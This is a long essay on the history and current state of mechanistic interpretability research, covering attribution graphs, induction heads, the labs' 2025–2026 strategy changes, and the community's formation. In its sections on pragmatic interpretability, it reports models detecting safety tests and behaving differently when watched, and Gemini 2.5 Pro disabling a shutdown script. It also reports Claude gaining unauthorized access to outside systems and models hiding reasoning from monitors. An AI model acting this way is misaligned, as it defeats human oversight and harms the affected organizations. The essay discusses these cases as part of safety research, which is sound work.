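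The substitute is a poor replacement on its own. In a smaller research model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt by reusing the original model's attention weights and adding the difference between the real and estimated MLP outputs as "error nodes". The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, but the correction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

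With the attention weights and normalization fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum over earlier features, tokens and errors. The strength of the connection from an earlier feature $s$ to a later one $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the paths between them. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 3, and its weight to a feature that promotes "Austin" is 0.5, the connection has a strength of 1.5.

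#### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In Anthropic's best-known example, Haiku has to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have memorized the answer, or it could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" excite features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the features that promote capitals both promote "Austin". A weaker connection runs directly from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorized shortcut as well.

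A raw graph is far too big to read, so the researchers prune it by how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes. Invented numbers show how this works. Each row gives the share of a node's input that comes from each source:

| Node | Sources of its input |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | Texas 40%, "name a capital" 40%, Dallas 10%, error 10% |
| Texas | Dallas 90%, error 10% |
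| "Name a capital" | The word "capital" 80%, error 20% |

The influence of Dallas is its direct share plus its share through Texas:

$$0.10 + 0.40 \times 0.90 = 0.46$$

In the same way, the word "capital" has an influence of 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. The remaining 0.22 comes from errors, which can't be traced further back. In real graphs, pruning removed about nine tenths of the nodes and lost about a fifth of the influence. People then grouped similar features by hand and labelled the groups.

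The last step is to test the graph on the original model. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The same swap gave "Atlanta" for Georgia and "Beijing" for China. This is good evidence because the graph predicted a particular new answer, which damaging the model wouldn't produce. But the researchers often had to change features by more than their natural range, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

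#### How often it works

Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the published cases, which come from that quarter, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Interpreting the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours.

An open-source library released in May 2025 lets other researchers draw attribution graphs for small public models, and its demonstration repeats the Dallas example on Gemma 2-2B, including the swaps. The success rate of one in four has not been replicated in this way. It is a judgement by the people who built the method, on prompts they chose.

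The most important gap is that the method takes attention weights as given. Its graphs therefore leave out the QK circuit, the half of the mechanism that determines where a head attends, which Elhage and colleagues had explained in 2021. One of Ameisen and colleagues' own examples of a failure is a text about visiting "Aunt Sally". The model has to predict "Sally" after a second "Aunt", which is a task for an induction head. The graph shows information flowing from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the head attended there. The method fails on multiple-choice questions for the same reason.

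A later Anthropic paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), began to fill this gap. If the residual stream at two positions is approximately a sum of features with activations $a_m$ and $b_n$ and directions $d_m$ and $d_n$, the attention score between them splits into pairs:

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\,x_j \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\; d_m^T W_{QK}\,d_n$$

Researchers can then see which pairs of features made a head attend where it did. But with 100 active features at each position, each attention score in one head involves 10,000 pairs.

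The substitute may also produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. Anthropic showed this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), with a small network that computed absolute values. If one example came up often enough in training, a transcoder could learn a separate feature for it, as though the network had memorized the answer. Interventions on the original model can catch such mistakes, but only where researchers try them.

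### From every image to one prompt

Some of the 2020 programme survives in this work. Researchers still describe circuits as features joined by weighted connections. They now routinely change part of a circuit to see whether the output changes as predicted, a test Olah and colleagues had planned for the circuit that detects dog heads.

However, an attribution graph holds for only one prompt, whereas the account of the curve detectors' weights held for every image. A different question about capitals may have a different graph. Ameisen and colleagues also examined weights that apply to all prompts, but many of the large ones connected features that are never active together, which they attributed to superposition. Restricting a graph to the features active on one prompt removes these connections, but the graph then no longer describes the model in general.

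The units of analysis have also changed. The curve circuits consisted of the network's own neurons and the GPT-2 circuit of the model's own attention heads, whereas an attribution graph consists of features from a second network. Cammarata's essay objects to this change. He writes that researchers who work this way keep designing more sophisticated ways to reconstruct the network and usually ignore the original. Tracing circuits through raw neurons partly meets his objection because it needs no second network, but it still explains one prompt, or a set of similar prompts, at a time.

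### DeepMind's team changes direction

On 1 December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) and measure its progress on concrete tasks. The signatories included Conmy, Neel Nanda and János Kramár, who had all done circuit analysis themselves, Nanda and Kramár on the Chinchilla circuit analysis.

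They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own, and listed the main obstacles:

- Models store features in superposition, possibly across several layers at once.
- Important behaviour now involves long conversations, randomly sampled text and the use of tools.
- Autoencoders and similar methods leave a large error that shows no sign of going away.
- Models repair themselves when researchers remove a component, which makes the results of ablations hard to read.
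- Models designed to be interpretable are still too expensive to build at the scale of the best ones.

The backup name movers had already shown self-repair in 2022. The second obstacle, which is newer and may be the most serious for attribution graphs, is that each graph explains only one token. If an AI agent writes 2,000 tokens during a task and each graph takes two hours to interpret, explaining the whole transcript would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Software could speed this up, and most tokens probably don't need a graph, but researchers would have to know in advance which ones do.

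Google DeepMind's team called full reverse-engineering one bet among several, and thought an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. They did not say that it was impossible or that others should stop pursuing it. Nanda has sounded more pessimistic. In the summary of Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

#### What pragmatic work looks like

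The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. In safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders. In a talk at the time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew the same lesson, that researchers should try simple methods first.

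The DeepMind researchers pointed out that adding or subtracting a vector can have side effects, so a change in behaviour in such experiments doesn't prove that the model's awareness of the test had caused the earlier result. They still thought the case showed that a partial understanding of a model can be useful. The case involved no circuit, and they said that much of what they now proposed was not mechanistic interpretability.

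In another case, the researchers barely looked inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, although its behavior had looked like a drive for self-preservation. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over the task, it complied every time.

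They had spent much of 2024 lowering the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, and later realized that they did not know how useful a lower error was. They had learned far more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful prompts, so they now wanted to judge ambitious reverse-engineering in the same way. Autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

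#### What remains of basic science

The DeepMind team still supported curiosity-driven research, but with limits. Researchers choose a realistic setting, explore it freely for a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, and then have to find an objective test of what they think they have learned. If they can't, they should usually move on.

One project they supervised compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. The ordinary model could also continue sensibly from "Wait", so the researchers guessed that it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right points. To test this, they let the ordinary model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial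 part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers had explained what training changed and confirmed the explanation with a prediction, without tracing a circuit.

The team leaves toy models and small ones such as GPT-2 Small off its list of promising settings because findings there may be quirks that don't carry over to the best models. Projects on them now have to meet a higher standard. Most of the circuits that made the field well known came from such models, so this standard would have made it much harder to start the work on induction heads or on the name circuit.

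### Anthropic's team follows

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had produced the work on induction heads and attribution graphs, announced its own change of aim a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Its priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, towards research that could help with AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

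DeepMind's team had stressed the disappointing progress of ambitious interpretability work, whereas Lindsey begins with the need for interpretability. Researchers had been able to monitor models largely by reading what they write, including their reasoning before an answer, but this may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If models do more of their thinking without writing it out, researchers have more need to look at their activations.

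Models had also caused real harm outside their tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other cases as serious. Such a search can establish what happened, but Lindsey argues that investigators also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability.

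#### Reading activations as text

The team's newer tools mostly show what a model represents rather than how it computes those representations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. The researchers train both copies together to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original.

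They used the method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. They then checked these findings by other means. This was necessary because the training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the vector, not directly for being true or readable.

Basic science continues, though at a different level. Lindsey describes a programme on model cognition and how training generalizes. It includes the Jacobian lens, which researchers use to see which concepts are present partway through a model's layers. The lens averages gradients over many positions in text, and the gradients at some positions are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced the noise by sorting the activations into clusters and learning which clusters to ignore. The improved lens more reliably showed the intermediate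 steps of a model's reasoning.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme also study individual neurons, and their work too has turned to safety. Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after training meant to make the models forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Whether knowledge is hidden or removed is a question about mechanism with an obvious practical use, which suggests that the two kinds of research are not always sharply divided.

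### Failure, maturity or urgency

Hendrycks and Hiscott had predicted this outcome in May 2025, before either announcement. They argued that reverse-engineering rests on the mistaken assumption that large networks can be understood from the bottom up. In their view, these networks are complex systems with countless weak interactions, and scientists don't study such systems that way. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow single molecules. They also argued that a model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain them, a much smaller model could presumably have done the same work.

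That argument counts against a complete explanation short enough to hold in one's head, but few researchers need one. A language model's weights contain an enormous number of facts, and a short description of how the model retrieves them can be correct without listing them. The simple rule for induction heads is a short explanation of something every sizeable transformer does, even though it leaves out part of what each head computes.

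Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that simplifying a model means discarding rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An explanation that covers 87% of a model's performance on a single type of sentence might still miss everything that matters for safety. Early readers of *Zoom In* worried about the unexplained 5% of a network, and none of the later work has resolved that concern.

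Their survey of the field's record is less convincing. They conclude that the returns have been roughly nonexistent, but their examples include saliency maps, which the circuits researchers had themselves rejected, and the BERT illusion, which concerned single numbers in a model's final output. They recommend working with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports that recommendation fairly well, since it used a simple steering vector, but it also counts against the idea that looking inside models has no practical value.

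Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, sees the scepticism as a normal stage, since many scientists once dismissed neural networks too. He thinks networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He also credits induction heads with helping researchers improve state space models, which are alternatives to the transformer that process text with a compact running memory.

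On safety, though, Potts conceded in August 2025 that he had no success story to offer. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions, without using circuit analysis as far as the public knew. He favoured relying mainly on adversarial testing in the short term, while investing in interpretability for when such tests stopped working.

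Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% was misleading because the test had stopped working. By the end of 2025 there was something close to the success story that Potts had wanted, but circuits had contributed little to it. Potts had also advised the field to diversify away from AI safety, but both laboratories have since moved their teams further towards it.

"Maturing" is therefore a generous description. A mature science usually applies the findings of its basic research, but the new safety work uses few of the circuits that researchers spent years tracing, though it does use their skills and some of their tools. DeepMind's announcement is best read as an admission that a strategy its researchers had seriously tried had fallen short. Urgency explains more of Anthropic's change, because the incidents and the worries about hidden reasoning are recent, but it would matter less if full reverse-engineering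 had looked close to success.

#### Objections to the change

Some researchers think the laboratories are giving up too soon. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be for. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and that reducing a risk is worthwhile even if it doesn't solve the whole problem. A longtime critic of the field praised Nanda for changing course in public, but called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

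*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how pragmatic research measures success. It argues that work on a model's internals takes a lot of resources and has to beat methods that need fewer on the same task, so projects survive if they score well, whether or not anyone has understood anything. Its example is natural language autoencoders. A researcher cannot trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model writing it may describe thoughts that were never there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' independent checks reduce this danger for the cases they published, but the checks are harder to apply when a tool monitors millions of conversations.

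Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on the ambitious programme. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as two of six directions within the field. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire published their case for readable neurons less than a month before Anthropic's announcement.

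If they are right about neurons, researchers would not need a substitute model, and both superposition and reconstruction error would matter much less. DeepMind's other obstacles would remain. Models would still compensate when researchers removed a component, and an agent's behaviour would still depend on thousands of tokens, each of which may involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

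## How a research community formed around the two results

In March 2020, mechanistic interpretability was a phrase in an article about an image classifier. By the time the two laboratories changed direction, it had its own workshops, training programmes, grants and reading lists. Many who joined the field in between learned it from the circuits thread and the Anthropic papers that followed. Some of the standing of these results therefore comes from the people who adopted and taught them, and would exist even if the evidence had been weaker.

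### What "mechanistic" came to mean

Before 2020, language researchers occasionally wrote about a model's "mechanisms" when they meant the algorithm inside it. Olah used the word to separate circuit analysis from saliency maps. By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe found, people were using "mechanistic interpretability" for four different things:

- research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning functions that turn some of its internal variables into others
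- any research that describes a network's internals, such as its weights or activations
- any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community
- any research on interpretability in AI, especially in language models

The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" widened in stages. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition, comparing their work to that of a programmer trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program. This definition describes a goal but doesn't specify which methods count. Reverse-engineering a network starts with looking inside it, and researchers soon applied the label to almost any study of a network's internals, whether or not they had shown that what they found affected the network's behavior.

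Other researchers wanted a stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. The standard account of induction heads would fail this test because it doesn't explain, for the sequence A B A B A, how the model recognizes a repeating two-token pattern or how it gets from attending to an earlier B to predicting another B. In slides for a talk on their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the stricter definition lacks wide support partly because it excludes induction heads.

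The label also came to depend on who had done the work. In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He credited activation patching to a paper that used it to edit facts in a language model, and he counted the technique as mechanistic but not the paper. The language researcher Jacob Andreas wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be mainly between authors' social networks.

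Even the contrast with saliency maps faded, as mechanistic researchers began using gradients to estimate how much each component matters, much as saliency methods do for pixels. In an online discussion, one critic also questioned the motive for the new name, suggesting that it had distanced Olah's work from methods with known weaknesses, and that mechanistic methods then repeatedly failed in the same ways. The criticism fits feature visualization fairly well, because a picture of what activates a neuron can look convincing and still mislead, as saliency maps had. It fits the curve detectors less well, since researchers tested them with drawings and rebuilt them by hand.

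More recently, some researchers have tried to make the term precise again. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey Saphra co-wrote, requires mechanistic analysis to engage with a model's internals and to use interventions to support causal claims. The survey still covers methods that don't meet these conditions, because correlations often help researchers decide where to intervene.

### Two groups studying the same kind of model

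Language researchers had been analysing the internals of neural networks since at least 2016, mostly to find out what the networks represented about grammar. Their BlackboxNLP workshop, first held in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. The dates that Saphra and Wiegreffe give show how separately the two groups developed:

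| Date | Language researchers | Circuits researchers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | First BlackboxNLP workshop | |
| March 2020 | | First public use of "mechanistic" in the circuits thread |
| July 2020 | First interpretability track at a main ACL conference | |
| December 2021 | | Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread begins |
| March 2022 | | Paper on induction heads |
| 2023 | BlackboxNLP panel on mechanistic interpretability | Workshop at MIT, and first self-described mechanistic papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference |
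| 2024 | | First mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, another such conference, and a new workshop series in New England |

In 2020 the two groups had little reason to meet. Machine learning researchers mostly treated images as their core subject and language as an application. Saphra counted references in that year's ICML papers and found that more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. The circuits thread was new within computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. When the circuits researchers moved to language models in 2021, they entered a field where others had similar goals and had already tried many of the same methods.

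The people who followed the two results often came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning altogether. Many worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because a better understanding of models might help companies build more dangerous ones.

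This arrangement made it easy for each group to misjudge the other. Mechanistic researchers rarely saw language researchers on their forums and could conclude that language researchers were not interested, but many of them did not know the forums existed. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit papers to ACL conferences, but they continued to prefer machine learning conferences and new workshops of their own. The ACL's preprint policy, which has since changed, had also discouraged some of them from submitting.

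### How newcomers learned the field

Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often start their history of language models in 2021 or 2022 and leave out earlier work by language researchers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* starts with a 1969 study of what simple networks can and cannot represent, and includes work from the 1980s on what trained networks had learned. But it too credits *Zoom In* and the feature visualizations that preceded it with laying the foundation of the modern field.

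An annotated reading list posted on a forum in late 2022 shows what beginners learned about the two results. It gave top priority to *Zoom In* and to Elhage and colleagues' paper on small transformers. It recommended reading all of *Zoom In* closely for its way of thinking, but warned that the essay did not prove its three claims, which were a starting point. It called the work on curve detectors a gold standard, but noted that some of its techniques would not carry over to other models.

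The list's author thought the paper on induction heads took rigour much too far, and recommended reading it more selectively. Beginners should study the key concepts, the argument from the timing of the phase change, and the argument about heads that translate and match patterns. They should also get a rough idea of the methods, but could skim or skip the rest.

The rest included the ablations, which Olsson and colleagues considered by far their strongest evidence, and the ratings that gave their confidence separately for small and large models. A beginner who followed this advice would remember a sudden jump in in-context learning and a head that seemed to learn from examples. These parts of the paper most encourage the broad claim that induction heads explain few-shot learning. We can't tell how many readers formed their view this way, but the advice shows how readers can lose a paper's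 careful qualifications even when nobody misreports it.

However, the list's author thought the shared timing of the phase change was somewhat overblown and suspected, from preliminary experiments, that it depended on the learning rate and on how a model represents position. Aoyama and colleagues later traced the timing mainly to two other training settings.

The list also pointed readers to EasyTransformer, a software library for this kind of research that later became TransformerLens. Such a library lets researchers read and change a model's internal activations without writing the code to do so. This makes it much easier for a student to find an induction head in a public model, but also makes the existing methods the natural place to start.

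#### Training, money and fashion

Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has become a key entry point into the field for people from outside machine learning. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at many elite universities discuss it and the risks of advanced AI over free meals. In 2024, Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that mechanistic interpretability was the topic that most excited researchers who had not yet started a doctorate.

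These incentives also affected language researchers who were already working on interpretability. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they increasingly described their work as mechanistic because students need advisers and funders need people to fund. Some of the field's apparent growth is therefore relabeling, which is not evidence for or against the original findings.

Anthropic's choices also shaped what others worked on. After *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in 2023, research on sparse autoencoders surged, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 examples from 2024 alone. Language researchers had been publishing on sparse representations since 2018 but had drawn far less attention. The Anthropic paper may have deserved more because its results were more impressive, but the community also took it up quickly because it already followed the company's work closely.

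In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe considered what would happen if the AI safety community lost faith in mechanistic interpretability. They expected that some researchers would leave and some funding would disappear, but that other researchers would continue out of scientific curiosity. The changes in research aims at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are an early test of this prediction, though both have kept their interpretability teams.

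### Who deserves the credit

Language researchers began to complain publicly in 2023 that newcomers were presenting old ideas as new. Some said that specific findings had already been published, and Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. Belinkov criticized one paper for ignoring about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Dan Hendrycks, later a prominent critic of mechanistic interpretability, co-wrote that paper, which was about representations rather than circuits. The complaint was evidently not limited to researchers who studied circuits.

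Research on attention heads had clear precedents. In 2019, several groups showed that the attention of some heads in language models follows grammatical relations, and one group supported this with causal evidence. Others sorted heads by the regular patterns in their attention. Language researchers had also debated whether attention explains a model's decisions at all, and many later mechanistic papers could have drawn on that debate.

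The second precedent is activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves its activations, then runs it on a similar sentence about the Colosseum, but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely, the component carries information about the right city. A graduate textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), measures the effect as

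$$\frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{Colosseum}}}{P_{\text{Eiffel}} - P_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of "Paris" in that run. If the probability is 90% for the Eiffel Tower, 2% for the Colosseum and 46% after patching, the effect is 44/88, or one half.

Vig et al. and Geiger et al. both applied this kind of intervention to neural networks in 2020, Vig's group in a study of gender bias, but Nanda's guide credited it to a 2022 paper. The mistake matters because patching became one of the field's standard methods. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a version of it to trace the circuit that chooses a name in GPT-2. The mistake does little to diminish the two founding results, though, because the circuits thread relied on reading weights and testing neurons with images, and the work on induction heads relied on weights, ablations and changes to the architecture.

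Some mechanistic researchers defended their neglect of academic work by criticizing its quality. The 2022 reading list explained that its author had rarely found this work useful, and thought too much of it asked whether people liked an explanation or looked for neat structures such as syntax trees, instead of working out what the model was doing. The list also described mechanistic work as hard to publish because it is often qualitative and does not fit the usual benchmarks. But it acknowledged that its author had not read widely, and that the academic work could quite plausibly be great and the dismissal mere chauvinism.

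A better defence is that the account of induction heads contained something new. Earlier researchers had described what single heads attend to, but Elhage and colleagues showed how one head writes information that another needs, and traced the connection through the weights of a small model. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that explaining how pairs of heads interact went beyond the earlier work, and report that it excited language researchers too. Their concession carries some weight because both had published on the inner workings of language models in 2019 and had reason to defend the older tradition. They also observe that mechanistic researchers more often check their claims about attention heads with causal experiments.

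The argument that credit was misallocated is therefore strong for methods and for the history that newcomers learn. It is much weaker for the central discovery, because nobody in the dispute seems to have pointed to an earlier paper describing the two-step mechanism of an induction head.

### Did the field defer too much to Olah?

The longtime critic who called DeepMind's change of direction foreseeable also urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship", with Olah as the example. On this view, researchers pursued reverse-engineering for years because they admired Olah, its leading advocate, and overlooked signs that it would not work.

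The comment drew so much disagreement that the critic added a note expressing surprise and asking readers to mark the parts they rejected. One commenter agreed that hero worship is a problem but thought it was common throughout society, and suggested that admiring someone can be a healthy motivation. Another defended the idea that a few people contribute far more than others and said that valuing them was one of the community's strengths, but conceded that the community tends to overvalue theory and curiosity compared with simple methods that work. Neither discussed whether researchers had trusted Olah's claims too readily.

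There is some evidence that they admired him unusually strongly. The 2022 reading list recommended everything else he had written and called him clearly the best interpretability researcher in the world, though its author admitted some bias.

The evidence is mixed on whether admiration kept people from checking his group's claims. Scherlis's group measured how much the simple description of an induction head left out, and its figures appeared with the 2022 paper. Chan and colleagues published a stricter test later that year. Both tests came from people close to the community. But the bolder and more influential claim, about few-shot learning in large models, had no direct test on induction heads until Crosbie and Shutova's ablations in 2024. Ablations in large models take a lot of compute, which explains part of the delay. Deference may explain some of it too, but the delay alone is not enough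 to show that.

### Four ways to depend on a paper

Counting citations would not settle how much later research relies on the two results, because a paper can depend on earlier work in at least four ways:

- Vocabulary: it uses terms that the earlier work introduced, such as "QK circuit".
- Tools: it reuses a procedure, such as the prefix-matching score.
- The empirical claim: its conclusions require what the earlier work claimed to be true.
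- Convention: it cites the earlier work because papers on the subject usually do.

If induction heads turn out to matter little for few-shot learning, only papers that rely on the empirical claim would need to change their conclusions. The vocabulary would remain useful, and a prefix-matching score would still measure where a head attends. Five works from 2026 illustrate these different kinds of dependence, but they are far too few to show how common each is.

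#### Vocabulary and tools

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) borrow mainly vocabulary from the two results. For each attention head, they measured the average attention from one kind of token, such as "October", to another across a large body of text. They then replaced the head's actual attention with this average, which ignores anything particular to the text at hand.

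Early in the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, they could replace every head this way without raising the loss. This stopped working at about the time induction began. The result independently supports the idea that attention starts to depend on context during this period, but it does not show how much of the change is due to induction heads.

Adler and colleagues describe heads in terms of QK and OV circuits, as Elhage and colleagues had done. They cite the 2022 induction-head paper only in a list of explanations for in-context learning, next to theories that a transformer imitates gradient descent, chooses among statistical algorithms or compresses a task into a vector. They write that their measure is compatible with any of these explanations. The citation is therefore mostly conventional, and their results would stand even if the paper's claim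 about large models were false.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* uses induction heads as its running example, with separate case studies on features, circuits and training. It reports that ablations support a causal role for induction heads in the attention-only model, and the strongest evidence from 2022 went no further. The smeared-key experiment showed that a change in architecture can determine whether and when a mechanism forms, and the work treats this idea as a forerunner of gradient routing. Gradient routing is a newer method that restricts which weights can learn a chosen concept, so that developers can later switch off the part of the network that contains it. The idea from the smeared-key experiment is useful regardless of how much of in-context learning induction heads explain.

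#### The empirical claim

The other three works rely more on the claim itself. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, studied a model that handles both text and speech. Each prompt contained a written sentence with a recording of it, followed by a new sentence for the model to read aloud. The model did noticeably better with one example, and a second helped further.

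To find induction heads, they adapted the prefix-matching score to measure attention to speech and text separately. In one test they removed the 50 heads with the highest speech scores, and in another the 50 with the highest text scores. Removing either set greatly reduced the model's ability to learn from the examples, while removing 50 random heads reduced it only slightly. Half of the top speech heads were not among the top text heads, and removing just those 25 impaired learning about as much as removing all 50 top speech heads.

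The measurements use a tool from 2022 but do not depend on the 2022 claim being true. The interpretation relies more on that claim. Pouw and colleagues write that Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning, and that Crosbie and Shutova later corroborated this. They present their own result as evidence that induction heads play a causal role in speech too. But they chose heads by prefix matching alone, as Crosbie and Shutova had, so some of the heads they removed may also have been function vector heads, and the experiment does not show which function the model lost.

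The textbook version of the claim may influence students most. Van Duijn and colleagues present induction heads as the prototypical circuit and call the discovery of these heads a landmark. They explain K-composition, report that the heads emerge as in-context learning improves sharply, and describe this as one of the first times anyone traced a complex ability to a specific algorithm. They recommend the Transformer Circuits Thread for further reading. The textbook credits Vig et al. for the analysis behind activation patching, so it avoids one of the omissions that annoyed language researchers.

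The claim has also reached people who do not study neural networks. In *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), a team of two human development researchers and two engineers, ask why people feel that an AI companion adapts to them. The paper cites induction heads as a confirmed mechanism behind some of this apparent adaptation. It correctly says that the ablations were on smaller models, but still treats them as confirming how a system seems to adapt to a particular person over a conversation.

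Fabes and colleagues use induction heads as a vivid example, but their conclusions do not depend on it. They want to show that talking to a companion changes the text it receives but not its weights. That is normally true whether the model uses induction heads, function vector heads or something nobody has found yet.

Of the five, only Pouw and colleagues attribute to the 2022 paper the view that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning. Neither they nor Fabes and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt, whose 2025 ablations are the main evidence against that view for few-shot learning in large models. The textbook's chapter on interpretability doesn't cite that paper either. The authors may not have come across it. Pouw and colleagues do cite a more recent test than the original, but that paper, by Crosbie and Shutova, calls induction heads "an Essential Mechanism" in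 its title.
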